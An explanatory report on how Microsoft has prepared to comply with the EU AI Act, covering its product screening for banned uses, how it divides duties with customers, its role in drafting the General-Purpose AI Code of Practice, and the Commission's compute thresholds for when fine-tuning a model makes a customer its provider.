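# Microsoft's plan for complying with the EU AI Act and its decision to sign the Code of Practice

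## What the AI Act requires and what Microsoft said about it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, with the last main set of duties now due in August 2028. The Act applies to Microsoft as a company that builds AI models, sells those of other companies, puts both into products and uses AI in its own offices. Its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton, published the company's main statement on compliance on 15 January 2025. In July 2025 Microsoft signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which model developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with part of the Act. Most of the public evidence on how Microsoft has carried out its plans comes from the company.

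### The layers of the Act

The Act regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk in its online guide to the law, *AI Act*. The levels run from minimal to unacceptable, and the Commission expects most systems to fall near the bottom.

The Act's strictest rules are the bans in Article 5. The Commission counts nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. Lawmakers added the ninth in 2026, and it took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban isn't limited to specialised "nudification" apps. Under the European Parliament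 and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a company can also break it by selling a general image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has no adequate safeguards against them. Microsoft offers general image tools, so it has to look at its filters as well as its sales policy.

High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet detailed requirements before selling them. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, including sorting job applications, scoring exams and helping decide who gets a loan. Annex I covers AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, such as surgical robots. In both cases the maker must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation,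 make human oversight possible and reach an adequate level of accuracy and security. A company can treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk. It must then record that assessment before launch and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities may ask to see the reasoning.

Article 50 adds lighter transparency duties. The maker of a chatbot must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. Makers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use AI to produce deepfakes must disclose that they did.

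The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models because developers can build them into many different products. Companies that put such models on the market must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act classifies the most capable models as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies that provide these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises compliance with these rules.

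### Providers, deployers and Microsoft's several roles

Most of these duties fall on the provider. Mondaq's *A World First* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under its own name, for payment or free of charge. A deployer, which is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own professional activity, has fewer duties. With a high-risk system, it must mainly follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. The Act covers Microsoft despite its American headquarters, because Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, applies to anyone who places AI on the EU market, wherever they are established.

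Which role Microsoft has depends on the product:

- With Phi, a family of language models that it trains itself, Microsoft is the provider of the model.
- With Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses reach OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI is the provider of the model and Microsoft is a supplier between OpenAI and the customer.
- Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft sells under its own name, is an AI system in the Act's sense. Microsoft is its provider even where another company's model does the work inside.
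- When Microsoft's own staff use Copilot in their jobs, the company is a deployer too.

If Microsoft built a tool purely for internal use, it would be both the provider and the deployer, because the definition of provider includes companies that put a system into service for themselves.

These differences already affect what Microsoft commits to. On its current page about the law, *Innovate with AI while complying with the EU AI Act*, Microsoft writes that "as an AI system provider" it is implementing the disclosures that Article 50 requires. For the third-party models in its Foundry catalogue, it offers only to give customers clarity on whether such disclosures are available.

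### The timetable, before and after the Omnibus

The original Article 113, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, set four main dates. The bans applied from 2 February 2025, as did a duty on companies to ensure their staff understand AI. The rules for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, though the Commission could not fine providers of those models until a year later. Most other provisions, including the transparency duties and the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products were due to apply from 2 August 2027.

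The Omnibus changed the later dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the August deadline, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament and Council explained in the preamble that they made the change mainly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies that would check compliance.

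| Duty | Date as first enacted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and child abuse material | None | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | In force |
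| Marking of output by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* includes extra time for older general-purpose models. This matters for a company like Microsoft, which had models on the market well before August 2025.

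The Omnibus gives makers of high-risk systems another sixteen months to comply for listed uses and twelve for products. Many systems get longer, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until August 2030 to comply. Regulators therefore cannot test any promises Microsoft made about high-risk systems against the Act's high-risk requirements before December 2027. Lawmakers also softened the staff-training duty, so companies must now take measures to support AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

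### Crampton's office and the order of the statements

Crampton has led Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI since 2019 and is the first person to hold her title. Before that, according to ChIPs Network's *Natasha Crampton*, she was lead counsel to the Aether Committee, which advises the company on responsible AI. Her office turns Microsoft's general principles into internal rules and works with outsiders on laws and standards. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report published by the OECD, the office also defines which uses of AI are restricted. Product teams must notify it of any "sensitive use", one that could significantly affect, for example, a person's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Crampton still held the post in July 2026, when Euronews interviewed her for *'AI sovereignty doesn't mean doing it alone,' says Microsoft's AI responsibility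 chief* (2026).

She supported the law's basic design early on. Information Age's *How does the Microsoft Office of Responsible AI ensure compliance?* reported that, at a Microsoft event in Brussels after the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, she welcomed the proposals and favoured a focus on higher-risk applications.

On 8 June 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, Microsoft (2023) announced three "AI Customer Commitments", its first statement that bears on the Act. The company said it would share what it had learned about responsible AI, including its internal standard and training material. It would also set up an assurance programme to help customers' applications on its platforms meet legal requirements. Finally, it would support customers in building their own AI governance, with the consultancies PwC and EY as its first partners. The AI Act does not appear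 by name in the announcement. In a January 2025 post, Crampton dated these commitments to "June of last year", which would mean June 2024, a year later than the actual date.

Microsoft published its first annual Responsible AI Transparency Report in May 2024 (*2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 2025). According to Crampton's later summary, it described a general method for managing risk, in which teams assess a product's likely impact, testers attack it to find weaknesses, and engineers then measure the risks and add filters and monitoring. The riskiest systems get additional oversight.

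The AI Pact of September 2024 is a set of voluntary pledges that the AI Office drafted so that companies would start preparing for the Act before its deadlines. According to the European Commission's announcement of 25 September, *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), signatories committed to at least three things: adopting a strategy for AI governance, identifying systems likely to count as high-risk, and promoting AI literacy among staff. Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* reported 115 first signatories, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI but not Meta or Mistral. More than half of the companies made additional pledges, for example on human oversight or labelling deepfakes. Crampton has claimed only the three core pledges for Microsoft.

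Signing the AI Pact is weak evidence of compliance. More than 230 companies have now signed, and the European Commission's page about the Pact states that the pledges are not legally binding. Microsoft, which has had an Office of Responsible AI since 2019, already had a governance strategy. Mapping its high-risk systems was more demanding, but the Pact did not require companies to publish the results.

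Microsoft's EU policy blog lists no posts by Crampton between the Act's entry into force and the end of 2024. The only entry from those months is a 29 August piece by the head of Microsoft Austria. The fullest account of the compliance plan therefore dates from January 2025, more than five months after the Act entered into force and eighteen days before the first bans applied, although much of the work it describes took place in 2024.

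### What Crampton promised in January 2025

Microsoft's *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act* contains three promises, the first of which is to build products and services that comply with the Act. Crampton wrote that working groups of engineers, lawyers and policy staff had spent months comparing the company's internal rules with the final text, and that the company had screened its existing products for banned uses. She said the main internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, needed less adjustment because its drafters had an early version of the Act in mind. Outsiders cannot inspect the working groups or their conclusions, so the evidence for this promise comes largely from Microsoft itself.

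Parts of her second promise, to help customers comply, are easier to check because much of the help consists of public documents and tools. She pointed to 33 "Transparency Notes" published since 2019, which describe what particular Microsoft services can and cannot do. The third promise was to help shape the detailed rules. Crampton counted more than 60 pieces of secondary regulation, such as guidelines and standards, that would decide what the Act means in practice. Many were unfinished or had not been started, which she saw as a chance to make them "efficient, effective, and aligned with emerging international norms". Microsoft was talking to the AI Office and national authorities and helping with work on the Code of Practice and technical standards. Her caution about unfinished rules proved justified, since late standards became one of the official reasons for the Omnibus.

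Crampton also wrote that Microsoft's contracts with its customers all contain a promise to obey the laws "applicable to Microsoft", one of which is the AI Act. The Act would bind Microsoft without this clause, but the clause probably gives customers a private remedy, since they could treat Microsoft's breach of the Act as a breach of contract.

The words "applicable to Microsoft" limit the promise to the duties that the law places on the company itself, leaving the customer's duties with the customer. If an employer uses Azure OpenAI Service to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and puts the tool into service under its own name, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must do the required testing and documentation. Microsoft, as a supplier, must give the employer information and technical assistance under Article 25. The Omnibus lets authorities enforce this duty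 with fines, but the duty is in the high-risk chapter, so it does not apply to such a tool until December 2027.

Microsoft's standard terms divide responsibility in the same way. Its Azure terms limit Microsoft's obligations for the customer's use of a product to those in the agreement or in applicable law. The Microsoft Customer Agreement makes the customer responsible for any use by its end users that breaks the agreement. Even in a paper meant to help customers with AI literacy, Microsoft (2025) advised readers to consult a lawyer about their own circumstances.

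On the day Crampton published her post, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Asking EU for Clarity on AI Developer Responsibility* (2025) reported that Microsoft was asking the EU to clarify what developers must do to prevent customers from breaking the new rules. The bans would take effect in less than three weeks, and fines under the Act can reach 7% of a company's global revenue.

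## How Microsoft checked for banned uses and divided duties with customers

Microsoft had to check its products against the Act's bans before the European Commission had explained how it interpreted them. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines two days later, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means, but their many practical examples would have helped anyone drafting screening questions.

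### The screening process

Microsoft began its review of existing products by writing a questionnaire to find out whether an AI system could involve a prohibited practice. It sent the questionnaire to its engineering teams through a central internal tool. Experts reviewed the answers and followed up with a team when something was unclear or needed further action. Crampton named changing a product's documentation and adding technical safeguards as possible remedies.

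New products go through the same questions, because Microsoft left them in the tool that teams use while building a system. Staff must also consult the internal, company-wide Restricted Use Policy before they develop or deploy AI. The policy identifies the AI systems that staff may not develop, deploy or market, and Microsoft has added the Act's prohibited practices to it.

Microsoft also prepared guidance to stop sales and marketing staff from offering general-purpose AI for a banned purpose. It changed its contracts to make clear that customers may not engage in prohibited practices. Crampton gave the example of the Generative AI Code of Conduct, the rules for customers of Microsoft's generative AI services, which expressly bans social scoring.

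Microsoft's codes of conduct are public, so outsiders can check the contract changes. In February 2025 Microsoft merged its generative AI code with those for its face and speech services, partly to align them better with laws such as the AI Act. The merged Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct has a counterpart to each of the Act's eight original bans. Its ban on social scoring was probably not new, because an undated version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* already contained one. That version dates from May 2024 or later, because it includes the clauses on police facial recognition that Duffy and Fendorf (2024), in *Cyber Week in Review*, reported as new that month. Compared with that version, the merged code adds two Article 5 bans, one on predicting criminality solely from a person's profile or personality and one on building facial recognition databases through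 untargeted scraping.

The review of existing products may have left a gap, because Crampton described it as covering systems that Microsoft owns. Article 5 does not use the terms "provider" and "deployer", so, according to PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act*, the bans apply to anyone who places a prohibited system on the market, under whatever brand. If that reading is right, Microsoft would need to do a similar check of other companies' AI systems that it puts on the market, and Crampton's post does not describe one.

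Microsoft does not appear to have published any results from the screening. In its 2025 transparency report, it repeated Crampton's account almost word for word, except to say that the sales guidance was now finished. It did not say how many systems the survey covered, how many answers led to a follow-up, or whether any product changed or left the market. No outside body appears to have published an assessment of the process.

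### An example: inferring emotions in a call centre

Suppose a Microsoft team has built a tool that listens to call-centre workers and alerts their managers when a worker sounds angry.

The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety purposes, as the law firm Wiggin explains. The ban covers only systems that use biometric data. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) gives facial expressions, posture, voice and the way a person types as examples. The Commission's guidelines describe as illegal a system very close to this product, which a call centre uses to track its employees' emotions through webcams and voice recognition. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban covers deployers and applies from recruitment to dismissal, so an employer who uses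 the tool would break the law too.

The first finding in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* is that the Act does not prohibit all emotion recognition. Small changes to the product can therefore take it outside the ban. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists exempt uses, including inferring emotions from written text, detecting fatigue and tracking the emotions of a call centre's customers. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the Commission's guidelines also allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for personal training if it does not share the data with HR staff.

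Microsoft's code for customers is stricter in some of these cases. It forbids them to infer emotions from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics in any setting, with no exception for medical use, safety or training.

| Version of the tool | Article 5, as the Commission reads it | Microsoft's code for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Infers workers' anger from their voices and alerts managers | Illegal | Not allowed |
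| Does the same for personal training, with no data going to HR | Legal | Not allowed |
| Infers callers' emotions from their voices | Outside the ban | Not allowed |
| Infers workers' mood from written messages | Outside the ban | Unclear, since writing might count as behaviour |
| Detects fatigue to prevent accidents | Outside the ban | Probably allowed, since fatigue is not an emotion |

If Microsoft had been selling the original tool in January 2025, the questionnaire should have flagged it. The team would have reported that the tool infers emotions from employees' voices, and an expert would presumably have told the team to remove that feature. A team proposing the tool today would face the same questions, and the Restricted Use Policy should stop the project before development begins.

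Microsoft might instead sell only a general speech service. Its sales guidance should then prevent staff from pitching the service to call centres as a way to monitor workers' moods. A customer that built such a tool anyway would break the code of conduct and could lose access to the service.

These checks depend heavily on what teams and customers tell Microsoft. By Microsoft's account, its experts start from the team's answers, so a misleading answer could end the inquiry early. An engineer might, for example, describe the tool as measuring "call quality" and never mention emotions. With customers, Microsoft relies on a code that they must follow "in good faith", on abuse monitoring and on reports through an online portal. Monitoring may detect violent or sexual content, but a call centre's recordings look much the same whether the customer wants to transcribe them or score them for anger.

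Training can make the teams' answers more reliable, and the Act's AI literacy duty calls for it. Microsoft's *The EU AI Act* (2025), a one-page note on this duty, describes online courses for different roles and a starter guide for vendors and customers. Microsoft also covers AI in its yearly ethics course for all employees, which 99% had completed by 22 January 2025. Completing the course does not show that an engineer would recognise a prohibited practice. The company has kept adding more specialised training, and according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), more than 4,000 people have attended its sessions on responsible AI since January 2026.

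### What Microsoft supplies and what customers must do

The law firm Harneys points out that most customers of a platform like Azure have no interest in prohibited practices. A more common problem is how to divide the work when a customer builds a Microsoft component into a high-risk system, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. Crampton called her answer "shared responsibility", in which Microsoft provides information and tools that the customer uses to meet its own duties.

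The information included 33 Transparency Notes by January 2025, along with answers to common questions about products such as Copilot. Microsoft also offers customers versions of tools that it uses itself:

- Purview Compliance Manager helps a company track its compliance with many sets of rules, including the AI Act.
- Azure AI Content Safety helps reduce harmful content.
- Azure AI Foundry includes tools for evaluating generative AI applications.
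- PyRIT is an open framework that Microsoft's red team, the staff who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, uses on its highest-risk models and systems.

In 2026 Microsoft began publishing documents called application and platform cards, and it had issued 20 by the time of that year's transparency report. The card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, covers the product's capabilities, intended uses and limitations. The cards also explain what customers can do to use a product responsibly.

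Even with these materials, the customer has to do most of the work on a high-risk system, from risk management to human oversight. A Transparency Note can describe the known weaknesses of the underlying service, but an employer has to test whether its own tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, because that depends on the employer's data and instructions.

Microsoft's contract already imposes some duties similar to those in the postponed high-risk rules. Under the Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, Microsoft requires customers to test their applications continuously, control inputs and outputs, disclose when AI produced a result and give users a way to report problems. Customers may not let an application make decisions that could seriously affect someone's job prospects or finances without appropriate human oversight.

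Microsoft has favoured this division since the Act was a draft. In *A Balancing Act*, published six months after the Commission proposed the law in 2021, the company asked lawmakers to add a separate role of "deployer" and to move a reference to technology suppliers from the preamble into the main text. It gave the example of a restaurant that uses a text analysis service to look for praise in customer reviews, which carries little risk. The restaurant could also use the service to search CVs for key words, which could affect applicants' rights. Microsoft argued that suppliers often cannot see how customers use their products, so accountability should lie with those closest to the people affected. It wanted the same principle to apply to the duty to monitor a system after sale.

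The final Act has both a deployer role and a duty on suppliers, as Microsoft requested. Many others also lobbied on the draft, so this does not prove that Microsoft's request changed it. Lawmakers also kept the heaviest duties on providers rather than deployers. In Microsoft's example, however, those duties would probably fall on the restaurant, because using a general system for a high-risk purpose would make it the provider.

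The main argument for this division is that the customer knows more about how the software is used. The restaurant knows that it is choosing between job applicants, which ones it has rejected, and which manager can overrule the software. Microsoft usually knows none of this. If the law made Microsoft answer for every use, the company would have reason to watch its customers more closely or to withdraw general tools that most customers use harmlessly. OpenAI takes a similar position in *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*, where it says that it has some technical safeguards but also expects customers to avoid illegal uses.

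The objection to this division of duties is that it shifts work and legal risk to companies with less expertise. A restaurant, for example, cannot retrain the model or examine its training data, so it has to rely on what the supplier discloses. The supplier can also build a safeguard once for thousands of customers, who would otherwise each have to devise their own.

Microsoft also knows more about some customers than it implied in its 2021 argument. An earlier code for Azure OpenAI Service required customers to register and limited them to the uses they had described when they applied, so Microsoft knew at least their stated purpose. The general rules in the 2025 code contain no such limit, though some services still require registration and approval. Microsoft also builds custom AI systems for particular customers, and it says these accounted for nearly 30% of the cases in its "sensitive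 use" review programme between July 2025 and June 2026. Because Microsoft knows from the start what these customers want, it is reasonable to expect more of it in such cases than of a supplier that sells the same text service to everyone.

The law is less clear on who is responsible when a customer uses AI in a banned way. Microsoft sought clarity on this in January 2025, Bloomberg Law reported. The Commission's guidelines the following month left unclear exactly whom Article 5 covers, according to PYMNTS. The law is now clearer on AI-made intimate images, because the ban added in 2026 can also apply to sellers of general image generators that lack adequate safeguards. Microsoft's code forbids customers from producing sexually explicit content, but a contract term alone is unlikely to count as an adequate safeguard.

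### The new Standard and the review counts

Crampton suggested in January 2025 that the Responsible AI Standard was already well suited to the Act. Microsoft has since rebuilt it, partly because of new regulation and partly because AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, create risks that the older rules did not fully address. According to Microsoft, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version. The company also analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws, but it is unclear from that figure which of the new requirements come from the AI Act.

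The new Standard separates what Microsoft must do as a developer from what it must do as a deployer. The Developer Chapter has different rules for models, platforms that customers build on, and finished applications. Core requirements apply to everything in each group, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents or the most advanced models. This should let Microsoft change the rules for agents, for instance, without rewriting everything else.

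The Standard's first Deployer Chapter covers Microsoft's use of AI applications from other companies. It fills a gap, because the Act's bans and training duty already apply to companies that use AI. The existing Restricted Use Policy barred staff from deploying certain systems but lacked full rules for using permitted ones.

Microsoft also changed how products enter review. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and the internal tool assigns the requirements that fit. Factual questions leave less room for wishful thinking than asking a team to judge how risky its own product is. But a wrong answer can still lead to the wrong requirements, and Microsoft has added quality controls to check that the assessments fit the product. It has also updated its whistleblower process to cover concerns about AI, which gives employees another way to report a problem that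 a team has left out.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. Its sensitive-use programme handled more than 450 cases in that year, about a quarter of the more than 1,900 submissions it has received since 2019. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous tools. Of the custom systems for customers, nearly 21% were in healthcare and life sciences and 10% in financial services. Microsoft uses the programme to identify early which products may fall into a legal category such as "high-risk", so the reviews are relevant to the Act even before the high-risk rules apply.

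The review system is busy, but its effect is hard to judge from these totals. They cover the whole company rather than its European business, and Microsoft does not say how many of the cases raised questions under the AI Act. The totals also do not include how many products Microsoft changed, delayed or withdrew because of the law. A higher total could reflect more thorough screening or just more AI products. Because teams submit their own work, the totals leave out any product that should have been reviewed but was never submitted.

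## Microsoft's part in writing the rules and its decision to sign the Code

When the AI Act entered into force, companies often could not tell from its requirements how to comply. Lawmakers had defined a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality", for example, without giving developers a test for it. They left such details to Commission guidelines, technical standards and codes of practice, and Crampton counted more than 60 such texts still to come.

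One reason was technical. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the Commission could not list precisely which capabilities make a model general-purpose, so it chose a threshold for training compute, which it can revise as the technology changes. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl, gives a political reason. It argues that negotiators weakened the binding duties on these models during a 36-hour session in December 2023 and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. On either account, companies still had a lot to lobby over after the Act passed.

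### The drafting of the Code

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code of Practice. The process opened with a plenary meeting on 30 September 2024, and the experts released a first draft on 14 November. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 and delivered the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the rules for general-purpose models took effect.

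The Code changed considerably during drafting. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, contained two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for providers of models with systemic risk. The final version also had two for all providers, but only ten for systemic risk. The lower number does not necessarily make the Code weaker, since the experts may have merged commitments. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that in March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including its rapporteur Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission to complain that the drafts watered down the Act.

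### What Microsoft asked for

The most specific evidence of Microsoft's proposals for the Code comes from a confidential Microsoft paper for EU governments, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw. Microsoft argued in the paper that the Code's requirements went beyond the Act, and it asked for changes on discrimination and copyright. Crampton's January 2025 post did not describe the company's proposals.

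The second draft of the Code listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that providers must assess. Microsoft asked to move it to a list of optional risks, and the third draft did so. Google had asked for the same change in identical wording. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as a sign that the companies coordinated, though both could have copied the passage from a trade association.

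A legal argument supports Microsoft's position. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but much smaller models can also discriminate. The harm often depends on how a model is used as well, and the high-risk rules are meant to deal with uses such as hiring. But a bias in one widely used model can spread to thousands of products, whose makers may be unable to remove it. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression organisation that took part in the drafting, also objected that the new wording let providers decide for themselves which risks were foreseeable.

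On copyright, Microsoft and Google opposed a measure that would have made providers check whether third-party datasets respected copyright, arguing that it would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft reduced this to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final copyright chapter omits the measure. Providers still face some pressure to disclose, because a separate documentation form covers how they obtained the rights to third-party data, but only authorities can request that information.

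At least one change went against the companies. Under the third draft, providers only had to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output, but the final text commits them to use technical safeguards against it and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms. Meta and business associations also lobbied on the drafts, so it is impossible to tell how much of any change was due to Microsoft.

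Less is known about Microsoft's work on technical standards. Crampton described the company as a longstanding contributor to standards for the Act's high-risk requirements from bodies such as the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. She did not name particular standards or say what Microsoft had proposed. This work could matter more than the Code in the long run, because a company that follows harmonised standards is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding duties, while signing the Code creates no such presumption.

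Crampton was more specific about documentation, where she wanted the EU's requirements to be consistent with the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Microsoft had helped develop that framework through the OECD. If the two matched, Microsoft could use much of the same material for both, but the EU would risk making its requirements no more demanding than those of a voluntary scheme.

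### The dispute over access

Microsoft also had opportunities to influence the Code that most participants lacked. The experts who chaired the working groups held separate workshops for model providers, and Microsoft was one of 15 American companies on the reported list of invitees, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations could not attend. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants in the meetings open to those organisations could not unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where others could vote for them. The organisers did not share minutes of the provider workshops, although they had promised to. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and van der Geest said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

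The Commission rejected the criticism. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His reply, as quoted there, did not address the separate workshops. Google had made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers.

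There was a reasonable case for some separate meetings, since providers know how they train and test their models, and a code that none of them could follow would be of little use. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. But this does not explain why the other participants received no minutes. The complaints continued near the end of the process. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025. They did not name Microsoft as one of the companies.

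A second complaint concerned the consultancies the Commission hired to support the drafting. One, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft promote Copilot in France and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, when it was already working for the AI Office. Another, the think tank CEPS, counted Microsoft among its corporate members. The consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, but the thirteen experts were responsible for the text. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaign groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be politically problematic. The groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

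### When fine-tuning makes a customer a provider

Businesses often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. Crampton had left open the question of when a business that does this becomes the provider of a new model, with duties of its own. The question affected many of Microsoft's customers.

In its guidelines of 18 July 2025, the Commission said that a customer who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the customer used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

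For many language models, the guidelines give a simple formula for estimating training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training, and D is the number of tokens, the words or parts of words it trains on. One of the Commission's example models has 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, so training it took about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, a third of which is 6 × 10^22.

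Suppose an insurer fine-tunes this model on 100 million tokens of its own correspondence. By the same formula, this takes 6 × 2.5 billion × 100 million operations, or 1.5 × 10^18, which is 1/40,000 of the threshold. Because the parameter count is the same in both calculations, the insurer would become a provider only if it used more than a third as many tokens as the original training did, or over four trillion.

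Customers often do not know how much compute the original training took. If they cannot reasonably find out or estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The table shows how long 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach each threshold, using the peak speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its example.

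| Original model | Threshold for the customer | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 × 10^23 operations | 6 × 10^22 | About 34 hours |
| Unknown compute, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 19 hours |
| 5 × 10^25 operations, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 390 days |
| Unknown compute, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 78 days |

A customer that lacks the real figure can therefore face a much lower threshold. The Code does little to fix this, because its standard documentation form marks compute and exact model size as information for authorities only. A customer could still ask for these figures, since signatories agree to provide further information that customers need to understand the model and meet their own duties under the Act, subject to trade secret protections.

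A customer that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the customer must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

In practice, the guidelines settle the question for most of Microsoft's customers, because the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. They are less clear about fine-tuning through a cloud service, where the customer supplies the data but may never control the model's weights (its learned parameters). The Commission says that control over the weights may help determine who made the modification, but that it will judge each case separately. The threshold also measures the size of a change better than its danger, which is presumably one reason the Commission calls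 it only indicative.

### What signatories commit to

The final Code has 40 measures in three chapters, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter applies to those whose models pose systemic risk.

The transparency chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), commits signatories to documenting each model before they put it on the EU market. They record, for example, how they obtained the training data and how much compute they used. They also keep old versions for ten years after the model's launch. Signatories give some of the information to businesses that build on the model, and the AI Office can request the rest. If one of these businesses needs more, the signatory normally has 14 days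 to supply it.

The copyright chapter deals mainly with collecting training data from the web. Signatories may not bypass paywalls, must exclude sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent large-scale infringers, and must obey robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated crawlers may collect from a website. They must also give rightsholders a way to complain. The Code encourages companies with search engines, such as Microsoft with Bing, to make sure that publishers who opt out of AI training do not lose visibility in search results as a direct result. A signatory that ignored this would not break a commitment.

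The safety and security chapter has ten commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists. A signatory first writes a framework for managing systemic risks. For each model, it then identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards where necessary. It must send the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, and later report serious incidents. It must protect the model against theft, unless a more capable model is already available for anyone to download. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could follow the same process and reach different decisions.

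Microsoft signed all three chapters of the Code. Companies without a systemic-risk model can also sign the safety chapter, so Microsoft's signature does not show that it has one. The signature also does not cover OpenAI's models in Azure, for which OpenAI has signed the Code separately.

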